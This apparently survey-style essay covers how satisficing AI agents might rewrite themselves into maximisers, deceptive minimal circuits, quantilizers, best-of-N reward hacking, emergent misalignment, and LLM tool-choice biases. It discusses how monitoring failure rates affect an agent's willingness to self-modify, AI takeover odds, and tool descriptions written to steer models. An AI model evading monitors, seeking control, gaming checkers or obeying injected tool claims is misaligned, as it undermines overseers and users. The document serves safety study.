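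In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain a "daemon", an unwanted agent with goals of its own. The hopeful intuition is that it can't, because a daemon solves the problem only to serve its goals, and a circuit that solved the problem directly could skip that reasoning and be smaller. But Christiano pointed out that the daemon's workings may be too scrambled to separate from the rest of the circuit, in which case no efficient procedure can turn the circuit into a smaller one that still works. This possibility rules out most of the obvious ways to prove that the smallest circuit is safe.

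Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that the smallest circuit that can solve a task can be deceptive. He showed that if the smallest circuit able to do well across a broad range of tasks works by searching for a good policy for each one, then one can construct tasks for which the smallest successful circuit is deceptive. A commenter noticed that the proof uses no property of deception and would work for many other traits. The proof therefore shows that deceptive minimal circuits can exist, but not how common they are among the smallest solutions to ordinary tasks.

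The unwanted agent can also come from the task itself. To play well against an opponent, a circuit may have to predict the opponent's moves, and so contain a model of the opponent. One commenter imagined an opponent who knows that later games will differ from the training games. The circuit's model of this opponent could help the circuit win in training and then make it lose afterwards. If examples like this are typical, the preference for small circuits isn't the cause of the problem (another commenter called it an innocent bystander), and penalising computation might still help.

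The developer fixes a network's size before training, and training tends to favour small parameter values within it, so gradient descent does not search for the smallest circuit. A later critic of Hubinger's argument also doubted its premise, arguing that search is not the most efficient way to do modern tasks on modern networks.

### What training prefers

The clearest evidence on ties between networks comes from ordinary applications. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues trained the same kinds of model repeatedly, varying only details such as the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters and other random choices. The resulting networks did equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data, but differently on tests that imitated real use, in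 fields including image recognition and medical prediction. The seed had broken the tie between the networks in a way the standard test could not detect.

Training can also consistently produce the same unintended solution. A reply to Belrose and Pope describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) in which an agent had to collect a coin in a video game. The coin always lay at the right-hand edge of the level, so going right earned the same reward as seeking the coin, and the agent learned to go right, which the developers did not want. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to seek it. The commenter took this as a sign that training does not choose at random from the vast number of strange policies that also fit the data.

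Experiments from 2025 found that training language models can produce broad habits where narrow ones would do. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, although a habit confined to code would also have fitted the examples. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied models that had learned to give harmful advice in one field. They could keep the harm within that field only by adding a penalty for changes to the model's other answers. Without the penalty, training produced general harmfulness, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the parameters.

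The training examples in these experiments were harmful, so the results are weak evidence about models trained on harmless data. But the models' tendency to spread the harm beyond one field resembles the way length weighting favours "delete every file" over "delete every file except the backups". Limiting the harm to one field is also an exception, and the models did not learn it until the researchers penalised them for leaving it out.

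## How likely is an indifferent agent to build or become a maximiser?

A threshold is an exception that makes a goal longer to write, as in "make paperclips, but stop when you expect nine" rather than "make paperclips". An agent that can rewrite its own program might drop the second half and so become a maximiser. AI safety researchers have discussed this destructive plan more than any other in the acceptable set, along with a variant in which the satisficer leaves itself unchanged and builds a separate maximiser to do the work.

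### Why the threshold lets the plan through

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* compares two agents with the same goal U and the same choices. The maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while the satisficer sometimes makes another, so the expected value of U is at least as high with the maximiser. If a satisficer has any acceptable strategy, it can also turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser choose the strategy, and this plan will normally be acceptable too.

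Armstrong then argued that if the strategy is complicated and the agent can rewrite itself simply, rewriting is the easier way to meet the threshold. He concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless programmers write exceedingly good rules against every variant of this workaround. A rule against self-modification would not be enough. One commenter worried mainly about a "minion" that the satisficer builds to gather resources and that may keep running unsupervised after the satisficer has met its threshold.

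Armstrong allowed one exception to the inequality, for a world in which other agents penalise maximisers. Rewriting can also go wrong. Let M be the expected utility of a working maximiser, t the threshold and p the chance that the attempt fails and achieves nothing, either because the new program breaks or because people notice and shut it down. The plan is acceptable as long as (1 − p)M ≥ t, or

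p ≤ 1 − t/M.

If M is 0.999 and the threshold is 0.95, the agent can accept a failure rate of up to about 5%. With a threshold of 0.5, it can accept about 50%. Monitoring that catches one attempt in ten would therefore make the plan unacceptable at the higher threshold but not at the lower one. A designer who lowers the threshold to make an agent more modest also makes riskier attempts acceptable to it.

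A commenter asked why an agent that already expects to meet its threshold wouldn't be satisfied to remain a satisficer. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would meet the threshold by itself, whereas staying a satisficer might not, because an agent content to stay as it is would never get anything done. That is a good reason for the agent to do something, but it doesn't favour rewriting itself as a maximiser over simply making the paperclips, so the agent still needs a tie-breaker if both plans are acceptable.

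### Nine paperclips now or ten later

Another commenter described a case in which a satisficer has a positive reason to switch. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten.

In a commenter's example, Sally is a satisficer whose target is an expected total of nine paperclips. She gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she is offered nine, which she can refuse in order to get ten. The commenter assumed that a satisficer can't refuse nine, since nine meets her target. Before the toss, her expected total as a satisficer is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below the target. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten, and her expected total would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Only switching meets the target, so she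 turns herself into a maximiser. Armstrong added a mention of the example to his post.

The result depends on Sally's tie-breaker. Once she has won the toss, 9 and 10 both meet her threshold, and the commenter's Sally takes whichever comes first. If she chose between them with a fair coin, she would expect 8.75, which is still too little. If she always took the last option, she would expect 9 and would not need to rewrite anything.

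The threshold also has to fall in a narrow range. If it is 8.5 or lower, Sally can stay as she is, and if it is above 9, no strategy is good enough. Even within that range she doesn't have to become a maximiser in general, since a binding promise to refuse the first prize would also give her 9.

Sally's difficulty comes from choosing one move at a time. An "updateless" agent chooses a whole strategy at the outset and follows it whatever it learns later. An updateless satisficer would compare 8.5 with 9 before the toss and plan to refuse the first prize, without rewriting itself. Armstrong concluded that such an agent would already behave like a maximiser. Another commenter replied that it stays closer to the original satisficer, because it can still apply its original tie-breaking rule whenever several strategies meet the threshold. The reply is right, because with a threshold of 8.5 both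 of Sally's strategies are acceptable, and an updateless Sally would have to pick between them like any other satisficer.

A cap on utility also removes Sally's reason to switch. If paperclips beyond nine are worth nothing to her, both prizes count as nine, and she expects 8.5 whatever she does. But she is then a maximiser with a capped goal. Armstrong and a critic in the comments eventually agreed that they disagreed only about which of the two agents should be called a "satisficer".

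### A door that opens one way

In *Reflective stability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the weakness more generally. An agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, when it can design a successor or change its own code, it will only create agents that think as it does in that respect. A paperclip maximiser's goal is stable because it only tries to build other paperclip maximisers. A satisficer is "reflectively consistent", because it approves of building another satisficer, but its satisficing isn't stable, because it may also approve of building a maximiser.

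*Other-izing*, an entry in Arbital's AI alignment wiki, warns that a satisficer that can't freely rewrite itself might still create parts that don't satisfice, inside itself or in its surroundings. Reasoning involves many small choices, such as which draft to keep or which sub-plan to pass to the next step. Returning the highest-scoring option is as easy at each of these steps as it is for whole plans. The agent can therefore come to maximise piece by piece without considering a plan to become a maximiser.

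A satisficer can approve a rewrite that turns it into a maximiser, but a maximiser will not approve changing back, so the risk builds up for an agent that rewrites itself often. Suppose each rewrite has a one in a thousand chance of producing a maximiser, and otherwise produces another satisficer like the first. After a thousand rewrites, the chance that the agent has become a maximiser is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if each rewrite also has a nine in a thousand chance of producing a program that presses its button and never rewrites itself again, the chance that the agent eventually becomes a maximiser is only one in ten.

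Work on self-modification suggests that indifference can lead to worse successors as easily as to stronger ones. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues (2016) proved that a perfect maximiser keeps acting optimally if it foresees how a rewrite will change its later actions. An agent that doesn't foresee this is indifferent to rewriting and might damage its own circuitry. A satisficer can be indifferent even with perfect foresight, as long as the rewritten agent still meets the threshold.

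Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that accept any plan within a margin ε of the best. In their model, an agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and values every later step at γ times the one before, so the most it can expect from any point onwards is 1/(1 − γ). They proved that the loss by step t is at most

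min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)),

and that the worst case comes close to this limit. Take γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. A successor that works perfectly for 66 steps and then does nothing for ever costs 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, as judged at the start. That is within the margin, so the agent may turn itself into this successor, and from step 67 it earns nothing.

This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say not every such agent would do so badly. They also assume the agent can modify itself without limit and nobody can correct it. They measure the agent's success at its own goal, so an agent that falls idle counts as a failure, though people worried about runaway paperclip production might well prefer that outcome.

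### Adding an upper bound

In the argument over capped goals, Armstrong's critic proposed an agent that scores 1 if its expected number of paperclips lies between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. Such an agent would strictly prefer not to become a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot that range. In 2017 Armstrong developed a design of this type, the doubly bounded satisficer, which acts to keep the expected value of its goal U between a lower and an upper bound.

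His post *Agents that don't become maximisers* explains why the second bound, an upper limit on expected utility, matters. An ordinary satisficer accepts any option with high enough expected utility, so if it accepts anything, it accepts what a maximiser would choose. With an upper limit, the maximiser's choice can be unacceptable because its expected utility is too high.

Armstrong's example has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, and an agent that wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. One action is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. A maximiser would get 5, 10 or 10, depending on which action is removed, for an average of 8.33, which is too high. Of the eight fixed policies, only two fall within the bounds, and both are circular. One of them takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, and averages exactly 5. Picking at random also averages 5. An agent that maximised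 U, or any other utility function over the three actions, would not have circular preferences.

This agent doesn't need to rewrite itself, because it can wait to see which action disappears, then take the action worth 5 if it remains and otherwise toss a coin between those worth 0 and 10. If the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11 instead, waiting can leave it with only 0 and 4. No mixture of those is worth more than 4, so it would want to change itself beforehand. Armstrong told a commenter that the design is highly unstable and will usually turn into something else very quickly.

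The agent may also become a maximiser of a different goal. If there is no uncertainty, for example, it can start maximising a goal worth 1 when U falls between the bounds and 0 otherwise. Once there is some uncertainty, such a maximiser has the same reason as the pink-car agent to go to extremes for a little more certainty.

The bounds also allow the agent to follow an extreme plan with some probability. If it wants an expected utility between 0.8 and 0.9, and an extreme plan achieves nearly 1, it can carry out that plan with probability 0.85 and otherwise do nothing. Armstrong acknowledged this failure and said the design isn't really any better than a satisficer in this respect.

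Requiring an agent to keep its expected utility permanently in the right range causes another problem. Armstrong noted in 2011 that, because expectations change only when new information arrives, a satisficer with this requirement would blind itself or turn itself off once it reached its threshold.

### Whether a maximiser is the easy option

The argument from ease has become more prominent since 2011. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes *Can we just make it lazy?*, which describes a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind and hand over all the work. It argues that an AI that does whatever gets the job done and then stops would probably find it just as easy to build such a mind once it was smart enough.

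Two plans that are "just as easy" are tied, so the tie-breaker decides which one the agent carries out. If the agent favours plans that take little effort, its choice depends on whose effort it counts. In an invented example, an agent has to label a library's photographs.

| Plan | Agent's own hours | Hours worked by everything involved |
|---|---|---|
| Label each photograph itself | 800 | 800 |
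| Write a program that labels them and stops | 30 | 40 |
| Build a maximiser of labelled photographs | 20 | no limit |

The agent builds the maximiser if it counts only its own hours, and writes the labelling program if it counts all the hours. If building the maximiser took 50 hours, the agent would write the labelling program either way. Armstrong compares a complicated strategy with a simple rewrite, but an agent can often build something that does only the current task.

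An agent that already scores and compares plans may be able to build a maximiser by copying itself and deleting the copy's stopping rule, perhaps by changing one line. But an agent can only hand its goal to a successor if it can state that goal, and a trained system may have no goal definite enough to state. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, points out that having motivations doesn't imply having a coherent long-term goal, since a motivation can be as small as wanting a closing bracket to follow an opening one.

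*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also in the book's supplement, predicts that developers who penalised an AI for trying too hard would get only "a surface patch", because pushing hard in one direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing a little and never building anything that pushes harder. The second way does need more exceptions, which simplicity biases tend to disfavour. But the supplement bases the prediction on a general reading of past research and gives no experiment in which a lazy system lost its laziness.

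### When something else in the agent cares

A perfectly indifferent satisficer is an idealisation, and any further preference, however weak, can break its ties. *Can the AI be satisfied*, another page of the supplement, argues that an AI with many preferences will be insatiable if even one of them is. It gives the example of a person, whose limited need for oxygen doesn't limit their wish for a better world. The argument holds if the AI maximises the sum of its preferences. If it uses the extra preferences only to choose among acceptable plans, a weak wish for more resources favours building a maximiser, while a weak wish to leave people undisturbed counts against it.

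Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that developers might have to manage. It proposes giving an AI the unintended things it wants if they are easy to provide, such as a high score on each task, as long as developers don't catch it undermining their control. In a simplified calculation, an AI that already gets 99% of what it could want has no reason to attempt a takeover unless it thinks its chance of success is above 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep providing these things. If it is 90% confident, the threshold is about 0.89.

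The post also describes how this could go wrong. If an AI's motivation is 90% easily satisfied wants and 10% ambitious, misaligned ones, then once the easy wants are satisfied, the ambitious ones essentially determine what it does, although it would still want to avoid being caught.

An AI could also behave like a maximiser without deciding to become one, for example if its training rewards a score with no natural stopping point. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran language models on simplified safety benchmarks modelled on biology and economics, and reported systematic failures resembling those of runaway optimisers. These results are evidence about how the models act on a given task, but the benchmarks don't test whether a model that had already done enough would go on to build a maximiser.

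## Does drawing plans from ordinary behaviour keep them ordinary?

An agent can build a maximiser only if its generator produces a plan to build one. Ordinary people hardly ever plan to do that, so an agent that draws its plans from something like ordinary human behaviour should hardly ever do it either. If the agent carries out the first plan that meets its threshold, the tie-breaker is whatever the generator tends to produce. Prophet benefited from trying patches in an order learned from human ones, and the hope is that a similar approach will work for plans in general.

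### Rerunning the world until a wish comes true

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until an outcome chosen by the user occurs. If the user asks for heads and then tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads. If the outcome is too unlikely, the device breaks down before the outcome occurs.

The user can also give each outcome its own reset probability. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, the odds shift from one to one to 99 to one in favour of tails. With a machine that dispenses money, a user who makes resets less likely for larger sums will tend to get as large a sum as possible. So the pump can work like a satisficer or come close to a maximiser.

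In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and their mother is trapped in a burning building. They show the pump her photograph and make resets less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The pump has a regret button and strongly avoids futures in which the user presses it, but a falling beam kills the user before they can. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

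Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". People think a wish is safe because plans they would hate never occur to them. In a 2024 note he stressed that his parable about wishes is about how complex human values are, and that he never meant that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand them.

### What the pump's prior favours

A commenter on the post disagreed with Yudkowsky, arguing that the pump chooses among futures according to their prior probability, or how likely each was before the wish. Rescuers carry people out of burning buildings much more often than explosions throw them out. If the user wishes for the mother to be over 100 metres away within 20 minutes, she will probably be rescued, but if the limit is five seconds, something strange may happen. The commenter concluded that only wishes with a very low prior probability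 are unsafe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rescue within 20 minutes has a one in ten chance and an explosion that throws her far enough has a one in 100,000 chance. Then only about one in 10,000 of the futures that grant the wish involves an explosion. If the limit is five seconds instead, a rescue might have a one in a billion chance and an explosion one in ten million, so 99% of the futures that grant the wish involve an explosion.

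The user in Yudkowsky's example also rewards distance, which favours the explosion. But even if the pump reset 99% of rescues and no explosions, the share of explosions under the 20-minute wish would rise only from 0.01% to about 1%. The reset probabilities would have to differ far more than that to make an explosion likely.

Other commenters disagreed about which prior the pump would use. One argued that it would sample from physics, not from anyone's expectations. Physics nearly settles large events a few minutes ahead, so the pump would need extremely unlikely quantum events to change them. The commenter guessed that this would favour futures in which particles move as little as possible, so a spot of heat setting off a chain reaction would be more likely than the fire engine coming five minutes early. Another commenter thought that small nudges would more easily change a firefighter's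 decision, make the mother jump, or corrupt the pump's own sensors.

They also disagreed about whether such a device amounts to a malicious genie. Yudkowsky's post mentions a project that tries to write wishes without loopholes for a genie that looks for them. But the pump has no mind and can't look for loopholes, so a commenter pointed out that the two might not be equivalent. The commenter added that if someone builds a machine that samples from a bizarre, inhuman distribution, the problem may lie in the machine and not in the wish. The reply was that physics is itself a bizarre distribution, and that a mature AI's choices might be quite bizarre too.

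The pump is imaginary, so its behaviour can't be tested, but it would act like a malicious genie only if most of the futures that grant the wish were harmful. That isn't true of every unlikely wish. Ten heads in a row has a chance of one in 1,024, and no dangerous event is more likely to produce it than ordinary coin tosses are. A hundred heads in a row has a chance of about one in 10³⁰. As another commenter observed, the pump becomes unreliable when a wish is about as unlikely as a sensor fault. A user who asks for a hundred heads would therefore probably get a faulty sensor, unless the time machine broke down first.

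### Drawing from the top of a distribution

Designers of an AI system may be able to choose a prior based on human behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor for a quantilizer, an agent that ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and then draws one at random from the top fraction, such as the top 10%. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. Taylor showed that the expected harm from relying on a top-10% quantilizer is at most ten times that from relying on the base distribution itself.

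A satisficer that draws its proposals from the same distribution behaves almost like a quantilizer. If one proposal in ten passes its test, it picks at random from that tenth. But a quantilizer's designer fixes the fraction in advance, whereas a satisficer's fraction shrinks as the task gets harder. If only one in 50,000 passes, the limit on the satisficer's expected harm is 50,000 times the expected harm of the base distribution.

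MIRI also suggested that a quantilizer can avoid the classic objection to satisficers, which is that building a maximiser is a good way to satisfice. A quantilizer will seldom build one if handing decisions to a maximiser is very unlikely under its base distribution.

In an online discussion of his theorems about satisficers, Turner raised a problem with this approach. Drawing once from a base distribution may be safe, but people who get a dull result will probably draw again until the agent does something interesting. The quantilizer's safety then depends on how safe the interesting plans are.

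Suppose that, out of 10,000 plans in a base distribution, 9,980 achieve nothing useful, 15 are useful and safe, and five are useful but involve seizing power. A single draw gives a power-seizing plan 0.05% of the time. A user who keeps drawing until a plan is useful gets a power-seizing plan 25% of the time.

### When ordinary plans stop working

For hard tasks it helps to write the risk, q(acceptable and destructive) / q(acceptable), as odds. Call every plan that isn't destructive ordinary, and let a kind of plan's pass rate be the share of its proposals that meet the threshold. Then

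odds of destruction = [q(destructive) / q(ordinary)] × [pass rate of destructive plans / pass rate of ordinary plans].

The generator's habits determine the odds in the left-hand bracket. The task and the test determine the ratio of pass rates on the right.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the generator's plans is destructive. On an easy task, destructive and ordinary plans pass equally often, so 0.1% of the plans that pass are destructive. On a hard task, 1% of destructive plans pass, compared with 0.001% of ordinary ones. Destructive plans are then 1,000 times as likely to pass, which raises their odds from 1:999 to 1,000:999, so about half of the plans that pass are destructive.

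| How many times as often destructive plans pass | Risk of a destructive plan |
|---|---|
| 1 (the easy task) | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 (the hard task) | 50% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

A developer who watches the agent only on easy tasks learns how often the generator proposes destructive plans, but not how much more often those plans pass than ordinary ones on hard tasks. A thousand easy runs would contain about one destructive plan, yet the same agent would choose destructive plans half the time on the hard task.

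A harder task doesn't raise the risk if it lowers the pass rates of ordinary and destructive plans by the same factor. The agent searches longer, but the risk stays at 0.1%. The risk rises when destructive plans keep working after ordinary ones have stopped. Bensinger argues that resources and the removal of threats help with almost any ambitious goal, which is a reason to expect this for some tasks. His argument applies poorly to proving a theorem, because seizing a power station doesn't make an invalid proof valid, although tampering with the proof checker might get it accepted.

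### Keeping the pass rates close

Splitting up the task can bring the pass rates closer together by making it easier for ordinary plans. Suppose the task has five steps, and an ordinary attempt at each succeeds one time in ten. All five then succeed with probability 0.1⁵, which is the 0.001% in the example. Destructive plans that succeed at each step about 40% of the time pass the whole task 1% of the time.

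Now suppose the agent has each step tested before it begins the next, and the generator proposes a destructive version of a step once in 1,000 proposals. Destructive proposals pass about four times as often as ordinary ones at each step, instead of 1,000 times as often for the whole task. The risk of accepting a destructive version is about 0.4% per step and 2% for the task. The agent also needs about 50 proposals instead of 50,000. This works only if someone can test each step separately, and it won't catch harm from combining steps that are harmless on their own.

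A limit on the number of proposals also helps. If the agent gives up after 1,000 proposals on the hard task, it carries out a destructive plan about 1% of the time and an ordinary one about 1% of the time, and otherwise does nothing. The limit stops helping if the user keeps restarting the agent until it succeeds, a habit that worried Turner.

Designers can also add a check for harm to the test. A test that caught 99% of the destructive plans on the hard task would cut the ratio of pass rates from 1,000 to 10 and the risk to 1%. The destructive plans that still passed would be those whose harm the test can't detect, and a longer search finds more of them.

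Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a simulated robot arm in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. The model controlling the arm proposed N short movements at a time. A checker predicted what each would do and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the one with the highest score. Because the robot takes the highest-scoring movement instead of the first acceptable one, a larger N gives it more chances to find a movement that the checker overrates.

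The researchers added errors to the checker, such as random errors of about ten centimetres in the predicted positions of objects. Their rule was to keep only the movements the checker predicted to be safe and choose the one that made the most progress. The number of decisions in which the robot chose an unsafe movement that the checker had predicted to be safe rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75 proposals. No rule based only on the checker's predictions can remove these cases.

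Even so, searching more did not make the robot less safe overall. Across all 60 test cases, the share of runs that broke a safety rule fell from 10.3% with one proposal to 9.1% with 75, averaged over three kinds of faulty checker. With a perfect checker it fell to 4.5%, so the faulty checkers lost most of the benefit of searching more. The clearest cases of violations rising with more searching come from tasks that the researchers chose because they showed the problem. In one, where the robot had to place a banana, violations rose from 40% with five proposals to 80% with 50, but each figure rests on only ten runs.

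Khattar and colleagues also let the robot choose at random among the proposed movements, with higher-scoring ones more likely. For one kind of faulty checker, this cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2% with 75 proposals and raised the share of tasks completed safely from 47.8% to 52.2%. The benefit was smaller when the predicted positions were wrong. Choosing almost uniformly lost most of the gain because it ignored the useful information in the scores.

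### Asking a language model again

Programmers often sample answers from a language model until one passes a check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that this is appealing because a system can in principle keep generating answers until one is correct. The method works with a proof checker, which never accepts a wrong proof. Unit tests and language models used as judges sometimes accept wrong answers, and more computing power doesn't help distinguish these from the right ones.

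Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, worked out how common the wrong ones should be. Let α be the probability that a model answers a problem correctly and ε the probability that the check accepts an incorrect answer. Correct answers always pass, so among accepted answers the odds of an incorrect one are

ε × (1 − α) / α.

If ε is 5%, about 5% of accepted answers are wrong on a problem the model gets right half the time, and about 49% are wrong on a problem it gets right one time in 20. The check is equally strict in both cases, but correct answers are rarer in the second.

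They tested this on mathematics problems, grouped by how many attempts the model needed to produce both an accepted answer and a rejected one. Human experts then reviewed a sample of the accepted answers.

| Attempts needed | Accepted answers that the experts judged wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

Two language models used as judges found far fewer errors, at most 24% in the hardest group. A developer who relied on them would underestimate how much a long search degrades the answers. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism but weak evidence of how common destructive plans are, because flawed solutions to mathematics problems are common and harmless.

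Theorists have also studied systems that take the highest-scoring of many answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking in this setting by a turning point, beyond which stronger selection keeps raising the score but the true quality of the chosen answers is lower than it was at that point. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that researchers have seen quality rise and then fall as the number of answers grows, and that combining several scoring models reduces the problem but does not remove it.

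More capable generators don't necessarily solve the problem. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed check, and adding judges can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted if the judges share blind spots. But stronger models also produce more correct answers, so the ratio of pass rates could move either way. A developer who upgrades the model and keeps the old test has to measure that ratio again.

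### Training on whatever passed

So far the generator has stayed the same however often the agent used it. Reinforcement learning changes it by making it more likely to produce whatever earned a reward. If the reward comes from passing a test, each round of training shifts the generator towards plans that pass it.

In the simplest case, training makes the generator copy the passing plans in the proportions in which they passed. Each round then multiplies the odds of a destructive plan by the ratio of its pass rate to that of an ordinary plan. Suppose destructive plans pass twice as often as ordinary ones on the training tasks. Ten rounds multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so a generator that began by proposing a destructive plan once in 1,000 times ends up proposing one about half the time. If this tendency carries over to easy tasks, where both kinds of plan pass equally often, the risk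 there is also about one half. A developer who measured the small gap in pass rates in only one round might have thought it harmless.

By the same arithmetic, destructive plans become rarer if the training test catches enough harm that they pass half as often as ordinary ones. Ten rounds then reduce their share of the proposals to about one in a million. Real training moves a model only part of the way in each round, so neither calculation is a forecast.

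Rao and colleagues observed part of this process in a related method, direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of an accepted answer relative to a rejected one. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, for several rounds. When it made 16 attempts at each problem, its average score on five sets of mathematics problems fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. They attribute the decline to lucky guesses, meaning solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The model also drifted further from its starting point with 16 attempts than with two (0.0071 against 0.0031 on a standard measure).

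The decline was small and did not happen with every model. Qwen3-8B scored almost the same with two attempts (56.7%) as with 16 (56.9%).

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the reference answer with 0 for 20% of the problems, so that a solution to one of these problems passed only if it ended in the wrong answer. With 16 attempts, the model found a solution that matched a corrupted answer in 28.1% of samples, compared with 4.3% for two attempts. But training with two attempts led to lower accuracy, 12.7% against 19.1%, because the search found too few usable examples.

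Their own method tries to avoid this trade-off by repairing failed attempts. The model makes two attempts, and if both fail, it sees one of them together with the right answer and writes a corrected version. The method keeps the correction only if its reasoning still leads to the right answer once that answer has been removed. This matched corrupted answers about as rarely as two attempts did (4.9%), and the model finished at 20.4%. The repaired solution stays close to something the model would ordinarily write, whereas a long search rewards whatever rare solution happens to pass. But someone must know the right answer beforehand, which is seldom possible when the plan is for a new real-world task.

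## What breaks ties in current language-model agents?

Most agents now use language models as their generators, and since 2025 researchers have measured what these models pick when several options will do. Some experiments offer an agent several tools that do the same job, so the choice is a pure tie. Others give the agent a task it can finish with or without doing damage. AI developers run most of the damage experiments themselves and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

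### Identical tools in a list

A tool here is a program that a language model can call, such as a weather service or an email sender. The model chooses a tool based on the name, description and list of inputs that the tool's provider wrote, without seeing how the program works.

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models requests, each with two copies of the same tool that had identical descriptions and inputs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 called the first copy correctly for 80.2% of the requests and the second for 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, called the first correctly for 76.7% and the second for none. GPT-4.1's preference of nearly six to one is stronger than passers-by's preference for the right-most of the identical stockings.

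The most direct comparison with a uniform random pick comes from Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*. They collected ten groups of five interchangeable tools from an online marketplace and wrote 100 requests for each group. Seven models answered every request five times, and the list rotated each time so that every tool came first once. For each group they computed

δ = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|,

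where Pᵢ is the share of picks that went to tool i. They then did the same with the share that went to each position in the list. A model that always takes the first tool scores 0.8 for position and 0 for tools, because the rotation puts each tool first equally often. A model that always takes the same tool scores 0.8 for tools and 0 for position. A uniform pick scores 0 for both.

| Model | Distance from uniform, by tool | Distance from uniform, by position |
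|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

A model that picks one of five options a fraction p of the time and splits the rest equally among the other four scores p − 0.2. Claude's 0.370 therefore matches the score of a model that picks one tool 57% of the time, and DeepSeek's 0.504 matches that of a model that picks one position 70% of the time.

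Within a group, a model usually strongly preferred either one tool or one position in the list, and seldom both. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely more on position when no tool clearly dominates, so list order seems to break ties when a model's other preferences don't. Five of the seven models also favoured mostly the same tools, although they came from five different companies. A user who spreads a job across several companies' models may therefore get much the same picks.

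### What wording changes

Blankenstein and colleagues tested what the preferences depend on by replacing parts of the tools' listings with random text and measuring, on the same scale, how much the models' choices shifted. Scrambling the descriptions of both the tools and their inputs shifted Gemini's choices by 0.450, and scrambling the description of only the most popular tool in each group shifted them by 0.419. Scrambling names had a smaller and less consistent effect. Even when names and descriptions were all random, the models did not choose evenly among the tools.

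They also gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, extra training on about 3.5 million tokens (fragments of text) filled with one tool's listing. That tool's share of the picks rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, which is good evidence that what a model read in training can break ties. But the effect was limited, since the share was still below the 20% that a uniform pick would have given the tool.

Tool providers can exploit these preferences. Faghih and colleagues added a sentence to one of two otherwise identical tools, claiming that it was the most effective function for the purpose and that models should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool 7.5 times as often as the original, with each tool listed first equally often. Across ten models, tools with this kind of claim had a usage rate of 81.8%, against 7.3% for the originals. Subtler edits worked on only some models. Adding "Developed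 by Google" raised a tool's usage rate with GPT-4.1 to 66.7%, against 46.5% for the original, but made no difference with Qwen2.5-7B.

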